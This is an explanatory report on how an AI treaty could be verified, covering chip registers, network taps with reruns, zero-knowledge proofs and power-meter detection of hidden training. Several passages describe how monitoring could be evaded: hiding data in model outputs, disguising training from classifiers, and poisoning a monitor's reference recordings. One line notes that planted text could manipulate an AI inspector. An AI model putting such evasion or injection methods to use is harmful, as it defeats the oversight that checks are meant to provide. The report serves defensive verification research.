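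Even the 300,000 chips would be a serious gap in a register. The sellers' records show most of them going to lawful buyers in other countries, so inspectors who relied on the records would look in the wrong places. IFP (2026) reports that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026, so inspectors who find one there also can't assume that someone smuggled it.

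But Beijing wouldn't necessarily hide smuggled chips from a treaty. Many may be working in ordinary commercial data centres, and China could declare them. Companies would be more willing to declare their chips if the agreement promised not to punish them or take the chips away. An amnesty would annoy people who enforce export controls, but without one the register would be missing many chips from the start.

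### How much could China hide before a deal?

The supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a Chinese effort to divert chips could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time a deal begins.

The range applies if the Chinese effort is competent and starts one year before the deal, and if the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China also has to obtain the chips without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so a diversion that American officials strongly suspected but couldn't prove would still count as a success. The range is an 80% interval, so the project sees a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

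Most chips are in giant data centres that use as much power as a small city, and the project expects investigators to trace most of the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. That leaves the small share that China could divert beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's estimate for the same plan, that 98.5% of chips would be traced, is therefore roughly at the worst end of the range.

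These shares are estimates for a modelled future in which a wise American government makes only good decisions. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would mean between 200,000 and 2.8 million hidden ones. Comments on the AI Futures Project's post give a median of 1.5 million, without allowing for the chance that someone later detects the covert project. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

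If a third of China's compute is smuggled, and China has about 15% of the world total as The Korea Times' rough figures suggest, then smuggled chips make up about 5% of the world's AI compute. That is more than three times the top of Plan A's range, which suggests that tracing 98.5% of chips would require far better records than exist now. The comparison doesn't refute Plan A's estimate, because smugglers built up this stock over several years under weak enforcement and Beijing might declare much of it. The same 660,000 would also be only 0.3% of the much larger stock in the scenario.

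The assumption of a one-year head start also looks optimistic. Governments often take longer than that to negotiate an arms control treaty, and one that expects a deal can start setting chips aside well before serious talks begin. Keeping better chip records from now on would make this harder, even without a treaty.

The estimate also covers only what China could hide. If the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, as the same rough figures suggest, hiding 1% of its chips would give it five times as many hidden chips as China would get by hiding 1%. China would want an equally careful estimate of what the United States could hide.

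Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez and Cox includes a related claim, that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Public evidence can't confirm this. Epoch AI has located only about half of the world's compute, but it concentrates on large sites that opened since 2024, so many of the sites it hasn't found may also be large. The claim is easier to believe if "large" includes sites of 5 MW, but inspectors would then have many more places to visit. Even if the claim is true, the remaining 1% would be more than 100,000 H100-equivalents today.

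Critics also worry that a covert project could learn from the research that the AI Futures Project's Plan A requires developers to publish. One critic imagines a company finding a way for models to keep learning after release, and says the news would be "a huge gift" to any hidden project. The plan's defenders reply that algorithms spread anyway, while compute doesn't. Plan A is therefore designed to make legal AI improve mainly through more compute, so that a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind every year. Under the MIRI draft, legal projects would not advance, so the same hidden stock would give a cheat a bigger advantage than under Plan A.

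### Training spread over many sites

Scher and Thiergart expect a government that breaks a training limit to spread the work over many sites, because one large site would be easier to spot. Their example is sites with 5,000 chips each. Based on the figures in the table, each site would use roughly 4 to 6 MW, far below the 100 MW at which Epoch AI starts to miss sites.

Slow connections between sites are the main obstacle to training one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model's weights after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of corrections is about 140 gigabytes, which would take 19 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. The computation for each step may take less than a minute, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time. Newer methods send far less data by letting each site train its own copy of the model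 for many steps before the sites combine their results, but this usually makes training somewhat less efficient.

Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several large, well-connected data centres. Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using machines on three continents. In 2026 Covenant AI released a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers' machines had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so the two runs used about 6 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

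The second run was already half of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but about 200 times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so training over the internet is a much more immediate problem for a low limit than for a high one. These were open projects that had no reason to hide their internet traffic. A covert project would have to hide its traffic or use private cables that someone might notice.

Using more sites also gives the verifier more chances. Suppose that inspectors have a 5% chance of finding any one small site, and that finding one doesn't depend on finding another. If the project has 20 sites, the chance that they find at least one is:

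1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the chance for each site is only 1%, the total chance falls to 18%. In practice, one discovery may lead to others, since the sites exchange data and probably share suppliers. But a government that hides all its sites in the same way may keep them all hidden.

More sites also need more staff, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and employee interviews would probably work well, and both have a long history in other fields. A technician can report a room full of unregistered chips without knowing what a model is for. But technicians must be able to report safely, which would be hard to guarantee in a country whose government is running the project.

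## Checking declared work by recording and rerunning it

A state could declare all its chips, put them in monitored data centres, and still train a forbidden model on them while reporting ordinary inference, so inspectors need to check what declared chips are doing. The most detailed proposals call for recording the data entering and leaving a data centre, then rerunning a random sample of the work to see whether the results match the owner's declaration.

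### Four questions and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work produce the declared models and outputs? Did that work obey the rules? Has the owner accounted for everything that the chips at known sites did? Does the state have undeclared sites?

Suppose a data centre reports that it spent March answering customers' requests with an approved model. The report would be false if the centre used another model. It could also be accurate but describe a forbidden use, such as helping a customer design a weapon. Or it could leave out a training run that used the same chips at night. Recording and rerunning can help with all of these problems, but not with hidden sites, which inspectors have to look for using chip records and searches.

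The paper proposes six "layers" of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run | The verifier has to trust the chips' suppliers, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and check it against the declaration | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
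| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs of activity | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

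According to the paper, any one of these layers could verify compliance alone if states implemented it fully, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. That seems optimistic, since the paper also says it is unclear how well the last three would work. But whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, so members could use them first.

The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's training limit in about a month, so the smallest training runs MIRI would forbid are below the scale these methods are meant for.

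### One request, from the cable to the rerun

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published in 2026 by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, describes how network taps and reruns could work together. Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would correct it. The design uses existing chips and, as far as possible, parts already on sale.

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The request enters a group of a few hundred AI chips through a cable, and the summary leaves through the same cable. A network tap copies all the traffic, including files and maintenance data, without identifying which part is the request. The tap then applies a hash function to the copy, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the contract would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows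 a practical way to find other data that produces the same one. The string is therefore a cryptographic commitment, which doesn't reveal the contract but prevents the chips' owner from later substituting a different one.

The verifier receives only these strings. The data centre's owner, the prover, keeps the original data and a list of which strings belong to which piece of work.

Later, the verifier picks some strings at random, including one that covers the contract. The prover must then feed the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre, together with details of the chips and software that did the work. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each cluster hashes the data to check that it matches the commitment, runs the declared model on the contract, and compares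 the new summary with the recorded one. It then checks whether the work was allowed.

A result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree, and it may show only that the string passed. If the prover can't produce data that matches the string, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different summary, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned, and members need a separate procedure to find out which.

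Checking whether the work was allowed is easy if the rule is a list of approved models, but much harder if the rule forbids certain uses, because somebody has to judge what the customer was trying to do. The draft suggests using AI systems as inspectors. In one existing scheme, Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". But the party being inspected could plant text in the files to manipulate the model.

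If the prover has to keep its data for years, the verifier can recheck old work with better software. A cheating prover would then have to guess which tricks future software will detect.

All of this assumes that data can't leave by another route. The verifier would need guards, cameras, and sensors for radio and sound signals that might carry data past the tap. The draft aims to make such signals too slow to be useful, because blocking them completely is probably impossible.

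### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The prover's secrets pass through two pieces of equipment supplied by the verifier, the tap and one of the clusters. The prover can't be sure what happens inside them, but it can watch what comes out. A passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover calculates the strings from its own copy of the data, so it would notice anything extra.

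The tap might still signal to the verifier through the timing or shape of its light pulses. To prevent this, a device owned by the prover receives the strings and resends them as new pulses with different timing. This device could alter the strings, so a second splitter lets the verifier compare what its tap sent with what the device resent. Each side therefore relies on its own electronics and on glass parts that both can inspect under a microscope.

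The verifier can use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust for the rerun. It gives them the contract and the model but not the recorded summary, then compares their summary with the recorded one on a simple computer that it does trust. The chips can't fake a match if they have no access to the recorded summary.

The verifier's cluster could deliberately report false disagreements, each of which could reveal one bit of the prover's data, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate. The clusters must also have different hardware and software, or one flaw could compromise them all.

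A chip that both sides trusted would make much of this equipment unnecessary, but nuclear arms control shows how hard it is to build one. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements may reveal the warhead's design. Researchers therefore developed "information barriers", instruments that analyse the measurements and show only whether the object passed. Both sides have to trust the instrument: the inspector needs to be sure that the host hasn't built it to pass everything, and the host that it doesn't secretly store the measurements. According to Cankaya, researchers have worked on this for three decades without building mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

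A manufacturer can sabotage a chip almost invisibly. Researchers have done it without adding any circuits, by changing the dopants, which are tiny amounts of other elements that control how transistors behave. Even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so checking a whole chip this way would be far harder than checking a simple instrument for inspecting warheads.

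### How many checks are enough

The verifier doesn't have to rerun everything, just as inspectors don't have to check every serial number. If a share p of the recorded workloads is falsely declared and the verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false declaration is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% false share | 0.1% false share | 0.01% false share |
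|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of workloads, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Three thousand checks are as informative for a billion workloads as for ten billion, so the method can work for very large data centres.

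The 95% figure depends on three assumptions. The prover must commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. Each check must expose any false declaration in the record it examines. If checks did so only half the time, 3,000 of them would have a 78% chance of exposing at least one. The records must also include all the work.

Some violations are also too rare for sampling to catch reliably. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% of which is 17 million. Sampling could reveal a large programme of forbidden use in such a fleet, but it would almost certainly miss a single request for help with a weapon.

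Sampling is better suited to large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP disguised as inference would be about 0.5% of that work. If each record covered the same amount of computing, checking 3,000 of the month's records would almost certainly find part of the run. If the run were spread over a year, it would be 0.04% of the year's work, and checking 3,000 of the year's records would find part of it 70% of the time. Checking 3,000 records every month would almost certainly catch it.

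More checks also mean more false alarms. If one honest rerun in 10,000 fails because of a malfunction, a round of 3,000 checks has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the data. To remove places where the prover could hide a message, it would also overwrite arbitrary numbers in the packets and send the packets on a fixed schedule. Some of those numbers must be random for security, so the prover and the verifier would each contribute a random number, and the device would use a combination that neither controls.

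Nobody has built the device. The team ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The team argues that existing equipment does similar jobs at full speed, and expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers.

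Installing taps at the edge of data centres should also be fairly cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that they would cost under 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or less than $1 million for one that cost $10 billion. The German stock exchange already uses similar devices to record its network traffic. Taps on the links between chips would have to handle far more data and would probably record only random samples of it. They would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million for the same data centre. Neither estimate has been tested, because nobody has installed a system like this in a large AI data centre.

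The fingerprinting paper also estimates how much data a cheat could still smuggle past the device. A language model usually picks each word partly at random. A rerun can use the same random numbers, but small calculation differences sometimes still change the choice. A cheat could use this uncertainty to hide a message in the model's answers. Based on work by Rinberg and colleagues, the paper puts the leftover capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be:

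200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a prover could smuggle out a forbidden one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip works at full speed and the prover controls every answer, but it shows that hashing alone isn't enough.

A more basic problem is that the device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but wouldn't stop the work itself. A state that planned to leave the agreement could train a forbidden model, keep it inside the data centre, and use it after expelling the inspectors. To prevent this, the verifier would need taps between the chips or some other check on how busy the chips are.

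The verifier could also order memory wipes. It would fill all the memory and storage with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it back. If the prover can return them quickly enough, it probably had no room to keep a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of chips and hours for its disks. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experiments, but nobody has shown that a verifier can tell from the timing whether an answer came from one server's memory or its neighbour's. A state could also copy the model elsewhere before a wipe, so inspectors would have to monitor anything staff took off the site.

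### Getting exactly the same answer

Reruns would be much more useful if rerunning honestly declared work always reproduced the original result exactly, but rounding can prevent this. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. If it then adds another 4, the result is still 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip processes together.

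*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that these differences are usually predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software and other settings stayed the same. The exceptions came from software for some compressed models, which added numbers in whatever order the chip finished calculating them. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found the same pattern in software that turns text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs in PyTorch, a common AI software library, were identical, but processing a different number of texts at once changed the results slightly.

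Cankaya then built an emulator, a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's AI chips on ordinary processors. It was tested on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about 4 billion weights. For one of the model's two main kinds of block, the emulator exactly reproduced the results from four types of Nvidia chip. For the other kind, it made no errors in 71 million intermediate numbers. The verifier therefore might not need the same chips as the prover.

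The prover would have to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. By comparison, an earlier method that forced chips to give the same result no matter how many requests they processed together reduced their throughput by about 20%.

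The rounding can also help expose cheating. If a chip processed five requests together but its owner declared only four, the last digits may reveal the extra one. This doesn't always work, because in some tests neighbouring numbers of requests gave identical results. Software designed to avoid the rounding differences would also remove this evidence, so a treaty might have to forbid such software.

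Rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time would take the verifier about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that in under three hours at 40% utilisation. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do enough checking with the emulator, but this estimate is calculated rather than measured, and the emulator isn't yet built for speed.

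The emulator has only been tested on Nvidia chips, so an agreement with China would need similar work on Huawei's. It also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya found that repeated runs of several such models matched exactly, and expects that emulating them will require no new kinds of arithmetic.

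*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* suggests a method that doesn't need the rerun to match the recorded output exactly. The verifier picks a recorded output, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. If the computation gives each token a probability of one half, the output could hide about one bit per token. At 99%, it could hide only about 0.015 bits per token. The rerun could happen on the prover's computers inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or on the verifier's computers inside an enclosure that the prover controls. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype, but reports no working system and gives no cost.

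### Why training is harder to check

An inference request is short and separate from other requests, so the verifier can rerun it alone. In a training run, each step changes the weights that the next step uses, so to rerun one step, the verifier needs the weights from just before it. For a model with 405 billion weights, one copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving the weights after each of a million steps would take about 810 petabytes. The prover could instead save them occasionally and recalculate the steps in between, but only if the calculation is exactly repeatable.

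Training is also harder to repeat exactly. Some of the software adds numbers in whatever order they become available, and forcing a fixed order slows the chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Larger models often need several chips to share the calculation for one layer. The settings that currently make this calculation repeatable slow the links between those chips by 64 to 89%. A faster method may be possible, but nobody has built one.

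Taps at the edge of a data centre also reveal less about training than about inference, because inference requests and answers cross the edge while most training traffic stays between the chips. To check training, the verifier would have to tap those fast internal links or treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit, which makes each rerun much larger. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also points out that training often uses random choices, which the prover would have to record so that a rerun could repeat them.

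In the meantime, members could limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, an idea that Scher and Thiergart explored. Each group could still answer requests, but training one large model across groups would be difficult. This limit doesn't require rerunning any work, but methods for training across distant sites are making slow connections less of an obstacle.

### Proofs that keep the work secret

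A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. This could remove the need for a sealed facility and for the verifier to put its own equipment near the prover's model.

These proofs already work for inference, but they are slow. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At 40% utilisation, the computation alone would take the same chip about 0.4 seconds, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

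Sampling makes this practical. One chip can produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 28 chips could produce about 3,000. Cankaya extrapolates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long, so the same number would require about 280 chips, or 0.14% of a fleet of 200,000. But zkLLM uses whole-number arithmetic, so it proves a slightly different computation from the one the AI chips performed. It also reveals the model's architecture.

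*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out each training step correctly from proofs that the training or the resulting model has some property. Checking a compute limit requires evidence about the steps. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows only that a particular model achieves a stated score, such as a certain loss, on particular data, so a developer could pass that test with a model that took ten times the permitted compute to train.

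Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a system that checks the steps of a training run. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training method. During training, the developer also commits to intermediate results at every step, while taps record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps and numbers at random, and the developer must prove that each number follows from the committed data and method. The proofs can include a running total of FLOP that must stay below a declared maximum, which a treaty with a training threshold would need.

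Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The new design avoids most of that cost because the developer reruns the challenged steps on ordinary AI chips and the proof only checks selected results. The team measured some parts of the system, including the slowdown from repeatable training, but nobody has run all of it together.

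The team thinks it could have a usable proof of concept in about 36 months, and lists thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, was done correctly. According to the paper, nobody has done this for a model with even a million weights. That claim is presumably about proofs of the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, since the paper also describes earlier systems that proved training steps for larger models with whole-number arithmetic. If the problem turns out to be a fundamental obstacle, the team would have to redesign its method.

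The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily, and training spread over several data centres, which anyone cheating would have good reason to use. Even if the 36-month estimate is right, the result would cover only part of what needs checking under a treaty.

### How soon a treaty could rely on this

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford University, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules for AI work in data centres but could do so after five years of serious work. It reaches this conclusion even though it assumes that algorithms may improve quickly, that developers can train efficiently across many small sites, and that inspections must cover even secret military uses.

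One scheme in the Oxford report would put monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential checks. Both sides would have to trust the same facility, which is the problem nuclear researchers struggled with. Cankaya's design avoids shared chips but needs more equipment and a guarded facility at each site. Nobody has tested either approach against a government determined to cheat.

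The forecast seems more believable for inference than for training. Most parts of an inference check exist in some form, and Cankaya and colleagues say a first demonstration would need only one AI server, one recording device and one server for the reruns. For training, the main cryptographic step is still unproven, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists cryptographic proof of training among the methods that still need research and development.

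A successful demonstration on one server would also leave the hardest problems unsolved. Members would have to install and guard this equipment at every large data centre, keep false alarms rare across billions of requests, and hire skilled attackers to look for ways around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states will be able to evade both the chip-based checks and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, intelligence and whistleblowers.

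## Checking declared work from the power chips draw

Inspectors might be able to work out what kind of work a declared chip is doing from a meter on a power cable. The verifier could own the meter and fit it to existing data centres, and so would not have to trust the prover's chips or software. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lists power, heat and network measurements among the ways to check chip use. So far, researchers have tested the idea only on small numbers of chips and in simulations.

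### Why training looks different

Each step of training ends with an update to the model's weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes this dip as the most distinctive feature of training. When many chips train one model together, they also stop computing at each step to exchange results. They pause at nearly the same time, so the whole data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second.

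Inference has no such update. The chip processes a user's prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then generates the answer one token at a time, limited mainly by memory speed. Requests arrive irregularly, and chips serving different users aren't synchronized, so their power peaks partly average out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training clusters have only about 3% of their power supply to spare at peak, compared with 21% for inference clusters. An idle chip draws very little current.

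The verifier can clamp a probe around the cable to sense the current's magnetic field. The probe doesn't connect to the model's weights or the users' prompts, but its readings could still reveal secrets, since other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even its weights. The verifier may not need very detailed readings, though. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded about 10 million samples a second, and their accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when they kept 38,000 a second.

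### Looking for training or for anything undeclared

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to interpret such measurements. One is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples of training and other work and sorts new recordings into those categories. The other is a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the prover's code, so they know what is running, and record the chips doing permitted work. Software later flags any activity that differs too much from those recordings.

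A classifier may miss training disguised in a way its examples didn't include. A signature check needs no examples of forbidden work, and to fool it, a cheater would have to imitate the particular work they had declared. But the check will also flag harmless work that nobody recorded beforehand.

Two teams published classifiers in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from sensors inside the chip, including power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

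| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One Nvidia H200 | Nine types of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips at once |
| Data | 930 recordings of ordinary work, 680 of disguised training | 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 98.2% |
| Detection of disguises the classifier had not seen | At least 99% for three disguises, 48 to 88% for the fourth | 92% on average, 43% for the hardest |

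Gargiulo and Kulp improved the weakest result to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the lull when the weights change. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, so it may be less effective against new ones. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. It caught every disguise after training on examples, but a state breaking a treaty wouldn't supply any.

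Disguises also slow training. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut its speed by 28 to 69%, and a 69% cut makes a run take more than three times as long. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several chips was easier to detect than training on one. They detected at least 99.6% of multi-chip training, even when the disguise was new to the classifier. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips.

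The internal sensors have a serious drawback for a treaty because the prover controls the software that reports their readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware to protect those reports. They also used an external meter to measure one desktop computer's power use at the wall socket, including power that the chip's own sensors could not detect. Some disguises made the rest of the computer use 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

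### Kimpson's test of a signature check

Kimpson tested a signature check on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint released in November 2026. Kimpson found no earlier study that had tested such a check with external measurements.

A probe recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described the pattern of current in each with 25 numbers. An algorithm learned from windows of declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and idling. It gave each new window a score for how unusual it looked. Kimpson set a threshold so that 5% of windows from a separate set of declared work scored above it. Since a single odd window means little, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows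 were above the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows of hidden training, under five kinds of disguise, without having learned from any of them. On the test day, Kimpson also ran 192 episodes of hidden training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in the middle of declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

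These results are impressive, but the test was narrower than they suggest. An alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 episodes began, and Kimpson counted those as detected. All the episodes used the same kind of disguise, which wasn't the kind that had caused the two classifiers the most trouble. Nobody adapted a disguise to beat this particular check, as a government would. The margin was also thin, with about 0.6% of ordinary answer-writing windows looking more unusual than the least unusual window of the best-hidden training.

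A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of answer-writing, while the signature check raised none. Two other classifiers, built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, did worse on Kimpson's data. One labelled all the prompt-reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden runs completely. The two experiments recorded current somewhat differently, which may explain part of the drop in performance. Still, a verifier couldn't assume that a classifier developed on its own chips would work on someone else's.

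An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI. A treaty using this method would therefore have to require members to declare every kind of work. That might be manageable for a site that runs one model, but Kimpson didn't test how well the method works with hundreds of models and constantly changing demand.

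### When the reference recordings are wrong

The check depends on two sets of recordings of declared work. The first trains the algorithm to recognize such work, and the second determines the threshold. Mistakes in these recordings can make the check fail, with or without warning.

If inspectors forget to record idling in either set, the monitor flags it as suspicious. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors would at least notice the problem.

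The result is worse when idling is missing from the first set but present in the second. The algorithm still scores idling as very unusual, but the threshold has to rise until only 5% of the second set is above it. In the test, it rose from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

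A dishonest prover could cause a similar failure by training secretly while inspectors make the recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows already in the second set, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden run. Training then made up 5% of the set, which was enough to raise the threshold to the level of training. If the first set contains training, the algorithm learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7% of that set, the monitor missed an entire run of undisguised training.

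Inspectors can test the monitor by openly running some training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This would expose the failure caused by idling, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not expose the failure caused by the 18 extra windows, because that monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that closely resembles declared work, so inspectors would still need examples of good disguises, though only to test the monitor.

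They would also have to supervise the recordings over several days, because a reference made from a few minutes of one run wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. They would need some other way to be sure that no training took place during the recordings, such as access to the code or recomputation. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when they verify warheads by comparing them with a sample, because they first have to know that the sample is a real warhead.

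### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. If every chip in a large data centre had its own monitor and the same rate applied, the total would be:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

That is about three a second, far more than inspectors could investigate.

The true figure could be very different, because this estimate rests on a single alarm. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 290 to 63,000 an hour for 100,000 chips. Even that range assumes that the chips do the same mixture of work as Kimpson's chip, which was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm occurred. The test day included less than half an hour of monitored answer-writing and no monitored prompt-reading. For answer-writing alone, Kimpson can only say that the rate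 is probably below 6.3 alarms an hour, which would allow up to 630,000 an hour on 100,000 busy chips. Other chips, models and days might also give different rates.

Requiring several chips to raise alarms together would help, since a large training run involves many chips at once. Suppose the chips sit in 12,500 servers of eight, and inspectors respond only when at least four chips in the same server raise an alarm in the same minute. At Kimpson's rate, a compliant chip has a chance of about 1 in 528 of raising one in any given minute. If the chips' false alarms are independent, the chance for one server in one minute is about:

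70 × (1/528)⁴ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

The 70 is the number of ways to choose four chips out of eight. Across all the servers, this would happen by accident about once every two months.

In practice, false alarms wouldn't be fully independent. A software update might make every chip in a server behave unusually at once. If only 1% of the 11,400 alarms came from causes that set off all eight chips in a server together, inspectors would still get about 14 server alerts an hour. Measuring how often chips raise false alarms together would be at least as useful as measuring the rate for one chip more precisely.

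### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on a site's power supply would combine the signals from all its chips. If N chips train together, the rhythm in the site's power grows in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the rhythm is therefore 100 times larger relative to the fluctuations than it would be with one chip.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this with simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their software follows the rhythm of training as it speeds up or slows down, which happens when chips overheat or parts fail. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the software detected undisguised training in at least 96% of the five-minute windows that contained it, and raised false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run.

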